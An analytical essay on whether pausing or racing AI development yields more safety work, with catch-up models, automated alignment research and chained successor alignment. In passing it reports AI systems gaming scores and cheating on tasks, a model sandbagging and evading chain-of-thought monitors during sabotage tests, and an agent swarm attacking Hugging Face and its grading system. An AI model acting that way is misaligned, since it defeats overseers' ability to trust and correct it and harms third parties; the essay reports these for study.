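Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard the race to superintelligence as suicidal, and they reject the conclusion as well as the premises in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that even if the smartest AI always needed a large share of the world's computing power, it might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon made possible a thousand AIs, each smarter and far faster than people. A modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person runs on about as much as a large light bulb, so AI could become much more efficient. If training takes far more compute than running the finished model, the same hardware can also run many copies once training ends.

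These jumps could happen without a pause. They are overhangs in the original or algorithmic sense, and training the next model sooner does not remove them. That weakens the case for racing, but a pause might still add a further jump.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that encountering smarter and smarter AIs as fast as possible would teach people how to make AI safe. They think alignment requires serial effort, in which each step has to wait for the one before. Belrose puts much more weight on researchers' access to strong models. She argues that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and spent their time on theory and toy experiments that have mostly turned out to be irrelevant or misleading. She expects another pause to bring back those conditions. But researchers in a pause today would still have models far more capable than any that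 existed before 2020, so they could probably learn more than researchers did then.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument Altman's excuse for rushing ahead, and say his later rush to build far more computing hardware showed it was hollow. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* also contrasts his hardware plans with his 2023 statement. Its author later commented that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025.

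This is better evidence about how seriously Altman took the argument than about whether the argument is right, but it does bear on the premises. More chips make it possible to run more copies of a powerful system, which increases the overhang in the original sense. Companies that have already signed large contracts may also keep receiving hardware during a pause. The expansion therefore weakens both Altman's reason for hurrying and, at least for a short pause, RobertM's expectation that hardware investment would fall.

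### A test of whether a pause gains or loses safety work

A simple calculation can combine what researchers learn during a pause with the time they lose afterwards. It is an illustration and does not come from a published source.

Suppose that without a pause, capability would reach some later level after t months. A pause of D months postpones this, but faster progress afterwards wins back a share c of the delay. Capability then reaches the same level after t + (1 − c)D months. D of those months belong to the pause, which leaves t − cD months of ordinary development. If a month of safety research during the pause produces q times as much as an ordinary month, the total by the time capability reaches that level is qD + t − cD instead of t. The pause has therefore changed the safety stock, measured in months of ordinary research, by

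(q − c) · D.

With q = 0.7, a 12-month pause leaves the stock larger by 6 months' work if c is 0.2, and smaller by 2.4 months' work if c is 0.9. Researchers do less per month during this pause than they normally would, but it still helps if developers make up less than 70 percent of the delay.

The next table gives the change in months of ordinary safety work for several values of q. The lowest value is Gan's figure for a pause that gives all compute to customers, and the highest is Gan's figure for a pause that moves capability compute to safety research.

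| Safety productivity during a 12-month pause (q) | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 0 | −4.8 |
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 2.16 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 15.1 |

If q is above 1, more safety work will have been done at every later level, even if the lab catches up completely. How the lab uses its researchers and computers during the pause can therefore matter more than how fast it moves afterwards. q should count only knowledge that is still useful when it is needed.

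The formula treats every ordinary month as equally productive. RobertM's first claim, which he does not dispute, is that months spent with nearly superhuman models are worth more. If each month lost to catch-up would have been worth p ordinary months, the change becomes (q − pc) · D. With p = 2 and q = 0.7, the pause loses safety work once c exceeds 0.35. Moderate catch-up can therefore reduce the total safety work if it removes the most productive months.

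### How the requirement curve changes the result

The catch-up share c varies with the level of capability. When a pause ends, developers have made up none of the delay, so c is zero and the safety stock is larger by the full qD. The share then rises as developers use up the backlog. A pause can therefore increase the safety stock soon after it ends but reduce it later.

Suppose a five-year pause begins when capability is 6 in the worked example from the beginning. Safety research runs at 70 percent of its usual rate during the pause, and capability then rises twice as fast as normal until it is back on its old schedule in year 16. The fixed requirement is again 10 units from C = 8 onward, and the convex one is 0.1C².

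| Capability C | Catch-up share | Stock, no pause | Stock, with pause | Fixed margin, no pause | Fixed margin, with pause | Convex margin, no pause | Convex margin, with pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 8 | 10.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 10 | 11.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 13 | 0.7 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 14.5 | 6 | 4.5 | −9.6 | −11.1 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 18.5 | 10 | 8.5 | −20 | −21.5 |

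With the fixed requirement, the pause works because the stock is large enough when danger begins at C = 8 and never falls below the requirement after that. The rebound later leaves the stock 1.5 units smaller than it would otherwise have been, but still larger than required.

With the convex requirement, the pause postpones the shortfall from C = 10 to about C = 10.9, but from C = 13 on, it makes the shortfall larger. Someone who thinks any shortfall is fatal would still favour this pause, because it slightly extends the safe period. Someone who thinks risk grows with the size of the shortfall, and that capability will reach 20 in any case, might oppose it.

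Convexity produces this reversal only in combination with catch-up. Without catch-up, the pause would add 3.5 units at every level above 6, whatever the curve, as the plain-pause result implies. A fixed requirement can also produce the reversal if it first applies after the rebound. If danger began only at C = 16 and required 15 units, there would be enough without a pause but not with one. Catch-up does the most harm when the hardest part of the requirement comes late, as it always does with a convex curve. With a fixed requirement, the hardest part may come soon after the pause.

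### Evidence on the size of the catch-up

The evidence on c is indirect. Some of it comes from the history of other technologies that people stopped developing for a while. AI Impacts concluded that other technologies don't show an overhang. A reader objected that AI may be different, because progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas progress in AI may depend on compute, which keeps getting cheaper.

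Belrose's hardware figures allow a rough estimate for a short pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it rises about 32 percent in one year. Gan notes that the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, or fourfold a year, so most of the growth must have come from larger budgets and longer training. If capability depends on how many times training compute has doubled, and only chip prices improve during a pause, a year's pause builds up 0.4 of a doubling where normal progress would have brought two. The lab could then win back about a fifth of the delay at once. If its stock of chips also kept growing at the old rate, the pause would build up both doublings, and c could approach 1. Spending on chips during a short pause therefore matters much more than improvements in the chips.

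Algorithms are harder to assess. AI Impacts thinks that labs prevented from increasing their training compute would probably not make much more algorithmic progress, because researchers and funding don't move easily from scaling compute to improving algorithms. It adds that some algorithmic improvements become possible, or become the best choice, only at large scale. If discovering better algorithms requires large experiments, labs accumulate fewer of them during a pause that forbids such experiments. But a lab with more computers can then discover them faster once the pause is over, so the need for large experiments doesn't by itself imply a low c.

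In Gan's model, compute keeps growing during a pause and speeds up research afterwards, which is the second half of this effect. If the lab pauses for a year at the start and then returns to using half its compute for capability research, Gan's formula gives the following dates.

| Capability on Gan's index | Month reached without a pause | Month reached after a 12-month pause | Catch-up share |
|---|---|---|---|
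| 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 9 | 17.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.29 | 12 | 19.0 | 0.42 |
| 0.49 | 15 | 21.1 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 18 | 23.2 | 0.56 |

The final share depends on how much compute speeds up research. If quadrupling the compute raised research speed by only 41 percent instead of doubling it, c would end at about 0.36. If it made research four times as fast, c would end at about 0.77. These figures all come from the model, not from measurements, and assume that a pause doesn't slow the growth of compute.

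At the original setting, a one-year pause in which all compute goes to customers (q = 0.5) leaves the final model with about three weeks less safety work than it would otherwise have had. If a pause of the same length and with the same rebound moves capability compute to safety instead, the final model has about 19 months more.

Fast catch-up can reduce risk by shortening the time the lab spends operating each dangerous model. In a version of the scenario where research produces no safety knowledge at all, a year's pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the lab waits, but faster progress afterwards removes 0.201. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.72 percentage points. Starting such a pause from month 12.8 onward raises the risk, because the model the lab keeps operating has become too dangerous. The benefit of fast catch-up depends on each step in capability carrying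 the same risk however quickly the lab takes it. Gan accepts that catch-up could add risk if hurrying makes each step more dangerous, and identifies this as the overhang worry. A pause can therefore lead to more safety work and still do harm if the lab catches up too recklessly.

We cannot calculate the catch-up share, c, from OpenAI's training pauses in 2026. Faster progress after a pause is not enough to show catch-up, since progress might have sped up anyway. We would need to know when each later model would have been ready without the pause. After a two-week pause, the next model would be about 11 days late if c were 0.2, and about a day and a half late if c were 0.9. Ordinary changes to a development schedule could easily hide that difference.

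### Limiting the pace after a pause

So far c has been something that happens to a lab once it resumes work, but a lab or its regulator can also choose it. Gan's "replay identity" shows how. Let K(u) be the lab's compute u months after the start and x₀ the share that would normally go to capability research. If compute grows at rate G and the lab starts τ months late, it can use the smaller share x₀e^(−Gτ), because

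x₀e^(−Gτ) · K(τ + u) = x₀ · K(u).

The right side is the research compute the lab would have had at the same stage without a pause. The left side is the research compute it has after the delay, which is a smaller share of a larger total. For a year's delay in the scenario, that share is the one eighth mentioned earlier, instead of one half. One eighth is enough at every stage because total compute is always four times what it was at the same stage of the original path. The lab therefore reaches every level of capability exactly 12 months late, and c is zero.

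The replay leaves 87.5 percent of compute for other purposes. If all of it goes to safety research, safety knowledge grows 2.59 times as fast as on the original path, so 18 months of renewed development produce as much as about 47 months on the original path. Customers would receive nothing during those 18 months. If safety research keeps its usual 5 percent instead, customers get 82.5 percent of the compute, compared with 45 percent on the original path, and catch-up still doesn't erase the gain from the pause.

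In this model, overhang is thus a resource as well as a danger. A lab could use its chips to rush through the dangerous levels, or to do safety research that protects it there. The chips provide that protection only if something keeps the lab from using them for capability research, even after the pause ends. A regulator would have to check how the lab divides its compute for as long as its capabilities keep rising. Gan notes that outsiders can detect large amounts of compute and distinguish training from ordinary use, but find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. A lab could catch up while appearing to comply by labelling some of its capability work as safety research.

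The one-eighth figure also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute only doubled during the year, the lab would need a quarter of it to reproduce the old path. If other labs had published better algorithms by then, the lab might progress faster than before with an eighth, so the limit would have to be lower. Fixing the share in advance can therefore allow faster or slower progress than intended, and a regulator would do better to track how quickly capability is rising.

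The requirement curve determines how long the limit has to last. In the worked example with a pause at C = 6, a developer facing the fixed requirement could return to full speed after passing C = 8, because its safety stock is already above 10 units and no later model will need more. With the convex requirement, holding capability to its old pace postpones the shortfall to about C = 12.7, compared with 10.9 if the developer catches up. Lifting the limit before then would lose some of that delay.

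## Advancing AI so that it can do safety research

One reason to build strong models early is to avoid a later jump. Another is that strong models may do much of the safety research. If they do it well enough, a developer who holds back capability also slows the research that would make the next system safe.

Strong models can also help safety research by giving researchers something to study. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, relies mainly on this benefit in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly. In his view, working on their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities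 could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, testing, better operations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he adds that AI systems are likely to be "among our best tools" for defending against careless or malicious AI.

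Amodei uses this argument to justify slowing down, though others use it to justify moving faster. If a year of research on today's models is worth far more than a year was in 2023, it makes sense to want more such years before the next big advance. The value of this research is a good reason to have built the current models, but it supports building stronger ones only if the insight they bring grows faster than the safety work they need.

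As before, advocates of an early pause can reply that the same models also speed up capability research, perhaps by more. Amodei agrees that they speed it up, and writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Capability is also easier to measure than alignment, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Capability researchers can score each new model on a benchmark, but alignment researchers can't safely deploy a model to find out whether it will take harmful actions.

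### Comparing the exponents

A small model, not taken from any of these authors, illustrates what must be true for each side to be right. Suppose capability C grows exponentially at rate g, and a year of safety research produces k·C^a units of work, where a measures how strongly better AI raises safety output. The safety work required is b·C^p, where p is 0 for a fixed requirement, 1 for a proportional one and more than 1 for a convex one.

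A small rise in capability, dC, takes dC/(gC) years, during which the safety stock grows by (k/g)·C^(a−1)·dC. If we add up these gains and ignore the starting stock, then for any a above zero and large C,

S ≈ (k/(ag)) · C^a, and so S/R ≈ (k/(abg)) · C^(a−p).

If a exceeds p, this ratio rises without limit and safety research eventually gets ahead, however fast capability grows. If p exceeds a, the ratio falls towards zero and safety research eventually falls behind, however slowly capability grows. If the two are equal, the ratio settles at k/(abg), which is above 1 only if g is below k/(ab). The unit of capability doesn't affect which exponent is larger, since replacing C with its square, for example, halves both.

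The next table shows what slowing down achieves in each case. The requirement is proportional to capability C, at 2C units of safety work. Capability starts at 1, and the world begins with exactly the 2 units it needs. Safety researchers produce C^a units a year.

| Exponent of safety output | Capability doubles every year | Every two years | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5 | Short until C = 2.9, in year 1.5 | Never short | Never short |
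| a = 1 | Short from the start, permanently | Never short | Never short |
| a = 0.5 | Short from the start, permanently | Short from C = 3.6, in year 3.7 | Short from C = 23, in year 18 |
| a = 0 | Short from the start, permanently | Short from C = 2, in year 2 | Short from C = 6.3, in year 10.6 |

When *a* is 1.5, a slower pace removes a dangerous period that would have ended anyway. When *a* is 0.5, it delays the shortfall by years but doesn't prevent it. When *a* is 1, the outcome depends entirely on the pace, and the threshold is a doubling time of about 17 months.

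The bottom row describes safety research that gets no help from AI. In the opening worked example, where capability rose by one unit a year, a constant output of safety research could always meet a requirement that rose slowly in proportion to capability. Under exponential growth it can't, because even a proportional requirement rises by more each year. Someone who expects exponential progress and a rising requirement therefore has to hope for a lot of automated safety research, or for capability to stop growing exponentially.

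In this model, slowing down always means more safety work is done by the time capability reaches a given level, but it doesn't always shorten the dangerous period. If the world starts with no safety stock, a is 3, and capability doubles every year, the shortfall ends after 13 months, at C = 2.15. If capability doubles every two years instead, the shortfall lasts 17 months but ends at C = 1.64. With no starting stock, faster growth ends the shortfall sooner whenever a is more than twice p. This is the best case for hurrying, but it is demanding because, with a proportional requirement, each doubling of capability would have to more than quadruple yearly safety output. Even then, the world would face stronger systems during the shortfall, so the overall danger might not be smaller.

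Poor transfer matters less here than one might expect, as long as a is above zero. Suppose every doubling of capability destroys half of the existing safety stock. The stock is smaller but still grows as C^a in the long run, so the comparison between a and p gives the same result. When both are 1, the stock is half as large, and the minimum doubling time for capability rises from 17 months to 33. If a is zero, the stock stops growing, and even a fixed requirement may stay out of reach.

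### When AI speeds up capability research too

So far g has been constant, which leaves out the reply that AI also speeds up capability research. To include it, let the growth rate be g·C^q, so that q measures how strongly better AI accelerates capability. A stronger model then produces more safety work per year but leaves fewer years at each level. The stock grows as C^(a−q), and safety research keeps pace in the long run only if

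a > p + q.

Anyone who cites automated safety research as a reason to build stronger models therefore has to show that it outweighs both the extra safety work those models require and the time they take away. If a is 1 and p is 0.5, the research easily outweighs both when capability grows at a constant rate, but not when q is 0.8.

If q is larger than a, the amount of further safety work is limited, however high capability gets. For example, if capability starts at 1 and doubles every two years at first, with a at 0.5, q at 1 and k at 1, less than 5.8 units of safety work are done from then on. A world that began with 2 units would never meet a fixed requirement of 10. The conclusion that a fixed requirement ends in safety therefore needs a second assumption, that capability research doesn't outpace safety research by too much.

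A developer can influence q. The principles that Amodei proposes for legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people setting the pace. In the model, a limit that holds growth at g sets q to zero but does not change a, so stronger models still produce more safety work. This is probably the most favourable way to use AI systems as researchers, but it requires somebody to keep them off capability work, or at least to slow the capability growth that results.

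### What automated researchers can do so far

The first question about a is whether AI can do safety research at all. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read the literature, propose a training method and try it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could build on one another's results but couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the experimenters rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

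The best methods reduced all ten faults but didn't eliminate them. In two runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers' proposals covered seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

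The comparison favours the agents because only they could test and revise their methods. Each automated result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues accept both points and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests and agents search for methods that pass them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a task with no score to improve. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked the original authors to review what the agents produced. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resembles a model's training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented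 processors and access to the open internet.

The agents did all of the engineering, including literature reviews, repairs to crashed machines and hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But human reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with sensible hypotheses similar to the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. In the personas project, an agent that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the design. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

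Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

The main runs of both experiments used Opus 4.8, so the difference in results comes from the task, not the model. In Chen's experiment, the agents tended to settle on one familiar method for each fault and refine it. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Settling early works well when a score shows whether the refinements are helping, but the other experiment had no such score, and there it ruined the papers.

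There may therefore be no single value of a. Better AI could make measurable safety work much faster but barely speed up open-ended work. Suppose researchers spend 70 percent of their time on measurable tasks and 30 percent on open-ended ones, and a project needs both. Making the measurable part 20 times as fast only about triples the project's overall speed. Even if the measurable part took no time at all, the project would go only 3.3 times as fast. Near that limit, a is effectively zero until AI improves at the open-ended tasks.

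The same reasoning applies to capability research, though a smaller share of it may be open-ended. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on improving well-defined scores. If little of it does, current agents may already help capability more than safety. Chen and colleagues' method can try hundreds of ideas because each test takes about half an hour, but they are concerned that some serious faults may appear only when an agent works for days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

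Some of the apparent safety output may also be worthless. A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of Chen's 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Bowkis and colleagues cite higher figures from tests that invite cheating, such as 45 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. If agents learn to produce research that looks right to reviewers, their measured output can rise faster than the safety stock.

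### Whether stronger models need more safety work

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model may be an example of a rising requirement. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that this works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it underperformed on purpose without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond the chain of thought.

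But the same document reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. So one kind of safety work became harder while the behaviour it guards against became rarer, and the total amount of safety work required could rise or fall. The effect is especially uncertain because a model that hides its reasoning better might also receive fewer flags. OpenAI says its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade.

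How hard a model is to monitor also depends on how its developer builds it. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design in which a model passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts Fortune interviewed weren't sure that this made Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called for an industry standard on the matter. If he is right that a standard would help, the amount of safety work a model needs depends partly on design choices, and two equally capable models could need very different amounts.

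There are more general reasons to expect p to be above zero. Bowkis and colleagues argue that as models improve, they can pursue more kinds of misaligned strategies, so researchers have more to test for, and the models' own research becomes harder for people to check. Amodei's worry about an incident at OpenAI is another reason. A swarm of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the system grading their performance. The damage was minimal, but he thinks a more capable swarm that was equally misaligned could have been catastrophic, and that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over much of the internet's machinery. If the harm from a given fault grows with capability, developers have to make the fault rarer to keep the risk from rising.

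We can't infer how large p is from any of these reasons. Preventing an incident that would be catastrophic at twice the capability might take ten times as much safety work, or only one good fix.

### Why nobody has measured a or p

The exponents a and p describe changes between models, but the main experiments on automated research each cover only one model. The finding that Opus 4.8 beats 28 people at a task is evidence about k, the level of safety output. To estimate a, someone would have to give several generations of models the same safety research and measure how much more the stronger ones achieved. To estimate p, they would have to measure how much work it took to bring each generation to the same level of risk. The monitor comparison between Astra and Sol covers two generations, but it shows only what got worse, not how much work would restore the old level of risk.

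Gan's problem with units also remains, because nobody can convert progress on a sycophancy benchmark into a reduction in hazard. Chen and colleagues call their evaluations proxies, and they didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

Comparing p with a would not require a perfect unit of capability. Suppose a new model doubles yearly safety output compared with the last one, while the work needed to keep risk acceptable triples. Then p is larger than a, whether we say that capability rose by 10 percent or fourfold. If capability research also became 50 percent faster, safety output would have to rise by a factor of more than 4.5 to keep pace. A laboratory could in principle collect such figures at each release. The increase in required safety work would be the hardest to measure, because safety researchers would need to know when risk had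 returned to its old level, which is the judgement they are least able to make.

### AI that aligns its successors

In the most ambitious version of the argument, people need to align only one generation of AI, which then aligns the next, and so on. Total safety work may still rise steeply with capability, but AI does the additional work, so the amount that people have to do levels off. Human researchers would then have a fixed amount of work to finish before somebody builds a system that needs it.

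Bowkis and colleagues describe how this might work. People and many copies of Agent N study how to align Agent N+1 and produce an overall estimate of the chance that it is scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. At first, people set the direction and make the difficult judgements, but later they act more like a funding body evaluating the results of a grant.

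The first condition is that the agent at the start of the chain isn't scheming. No trusted AI exists yet to confirm this, so people have to establish it themselves for a model strong enough to do useful alignment research. Astra shows why that may be hard. If a model told to underperform in tests can do so unnoticed, then passing those tests is weaker evidence about what it would do for reasons of its own.

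The gap between generations must also stay small. In the earlier model, assume that Agent N does all the work needed for its successor before the developer moves on. If each generation is λ times as capable as the last, the wait between generations is (b/k)·(λ^p − 1)·C^(p−a) years. With both exponents at 1 and the numbers from the table, doubling capability in one step takes two years. Doubling it in steps of 10 percent takes about 17 months, because each slightly better agent helps with the next step. A single fourfold step takes six years, while two doublings take four. A sudden jump in capability is therefore especially harmful to this plan, because it leaves the hardest task to an agent that is poorly equipped for it.

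Chen and colleagues tested something close to one link of the chain by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set used only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released version, after full training, scores 72 percent. This is encouraging, but the two models were close in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a common index. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve the same score that the experimenters reported, and people had already identified the faults it measured.

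Bowkis and colleagues are most concerned that the research could contain a mistake nobody notices, which could happen even with honest agents. The developer would then confidently deploy a misaligned model. This is worse than Agent N failing to find a way to align its successor, because the developer would know about that failure and could stop. People make unnoticed mistakes too, but they may have more trouble spotting an AI's, because its errors can be unlike human ones and training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch.

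Agents that share the same weights and training data may also share their errors, so a lot of evidence from them can be weaker than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that ten studies each have a 20 percent chance of missing that a model is scheming. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 5 percent chance of being false, and all fail when it is, the chance is at least 5 percent. This risk of shared error is why Bowkis and colleagues don't think more automated research will by itself produce a trustworthy assessment.

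Small chances of error also add up along the chain. If each generation has an independent 2 percent chance of wrongly approving its successor, the chance of at least one error in 20 generations is about 33 percent. Taking smaller steps reduces the work in each one but adds handovers. A long chain is safe only if assessments become more reliable as it goes on, which might happen if better agents are also better judges. Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to train such judges, and both have unsolved problems. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. The other is to break hard judgements into parts that people can check.

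People disagree about this plan partly because they disagree about how long the first links would take. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with what he calls the companies' "nebulous plans" for AI-assisted safety research. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If a exceeds p, each generation takes less time to align than the one before, and an agreement would mainly have to cover the first few generations. If p exceeds a, the time increases with each generation, and countries would have to keep slowing down for as long as they built stronger systems.

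## Foundational or near-term alignment research

A slowdown gives researchers more time, but they still have to choose what to study. Near-term research aims at current models and their immediate successors. Researchers can test and use the results immediately, but many may stop working as models improve. Foundational research aims at results that hold for AI of any capability or design. It may take decades and produce nothing usable, but anything it establishes should last. The better choice depends on when the safety work is needed and how well the results of each kind of research will still apply by then.

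### Agent foundations and prosaic alignment

The best-known foundational programme came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley. Its agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), starts from the claim that testing can't justify trust in a system smarter than its designers, because such a system may find strategies they never imagined. In one experiment the paper cites, a search algorithm was supposed to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. The paper concludes that designers also need a formal understanding of what problem a system should solve and why it will solve it.

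The agenda compares the state of the field to early thinking about chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which was to search the full tree of possible games. That search was infeasible, but the idea gave programmers a way to judge practical shortcuts. The agenda seeks similar concepts for intelligent agents. One of its topics is how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. Another is the "shutdown problem" of finding preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, but give it no reason to cause or prevent the button press.

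Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that almost any advanced AI would raise, so that the answers would help whether such AI came in ten years or a hundred. They left out topics that many others were already studying and those that people could safely delegate to AI. They admitted that early work might prove irrelevant, but thought that not preparing was a much larger risk.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI, argued in 2016 that developers might build AGI by giving existing methods more computing power, without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this "prosaic AGI" and put its probability above 10 percent. He thought researchers could start working on its alignment immediately, because the known alignment proposals depended little on the details still missing. Even if the right method depended entirely on one unknown detail, researchers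 could work on the most likely version of that detail. If that version had a one in four chance of being correct, knowing the detail in advance would make their work at most four times as efficient.

Some people at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody could be confident of this, since it is a claim about every method anyone might invent. Strong evidence of infeasibility would be valuable, because it would show that developers had to rely on coordination to avoid a catastrophe.

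Christiano wanted methods that would keep working as systems of the same general kind became far more capable, rather than patches for individual faults in current models. Research can lose its value because capability rises or because the design of the systems changes. Christiano accepted the second risk so that he would have something concrete to study, while MIRI tried to avoid both in its agenda.

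### Who holds each position now

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change had replaced research as MIRI's top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to halt frontier development for a very long time. Its Agent Foundations team was to leave at the end of June that year and continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) was surprised, arguing that a pause is useful only if people do something with the extra time, so an organisation that wants a pause should want to fund that work.

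The research continues on a small scale. *AI for agent foundations etc* (2026) lists Abram Demski, Alex Altair and Sam Eisenstat among the people involved. Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025) describes the field as an attempt to understand a real phenomenon, agents, almost entirely through mathematics, before anyone is sure which mathematical objects are the right ones. Altair accepts that this makes the research harder, but believes a good future requires it.

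In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) offers another defence. He argues that even if powerful AI arrives too soon for people to finish a theory, AIs can continue their unfinished work. Without that work, people would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. In the comments, Nikola Jurkovic adds that an agenda the laboratories don't respect will probably never get AI labour, so its supporters should work on their credibility now. John Wentworth disagrees, because he expects at least one laboratory to keep selling outsiders access to its models.

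Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, thinks short timelines make such research about ten times less useful. The research takes time away from monitoring, interpretability, other empirical work on existing models, and governance. A mistaken theory could also mislead the AI researchers who inherit it. He suspects that people who already do long-term theory find Nesov's argument attractive partly because it lets them continue that work.

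One tradition in alignment research plans for AI that arrives soon. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, calls this "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen very soon, or in a world much like today's. Amodei's enthusiasm for studying current models also fits the near-term approach. *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* reports an impression that many people now consider theory too slow for short timelines and put more weight on raising the alarm in public.

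Some current work does not fit neatly into either category. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses theoretical methods to study the kinds of systems companies already build. It seeks a theory of training that would predict, for instance, when a model is likely to develop scheming tendencies, so that developers could intervene before harm occurs.

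### Ord's considerations on timing

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) is the most systematic discussion of when to do each kind of work. It covers five considerations, which affect the case for early foundational research in different ways.

| Consideration | Meaning | Effect on early foundational research |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | Distant problems are hard to make out, so early work may address the wrong one | Against |
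| Course setting | Correcting a wrong direction gains more if it happens early | For, if the research shows which approaches can work |
| Self-improvement | Lasting skills are useful for longer if people acquire them early | For training researchers, whatever they then study |
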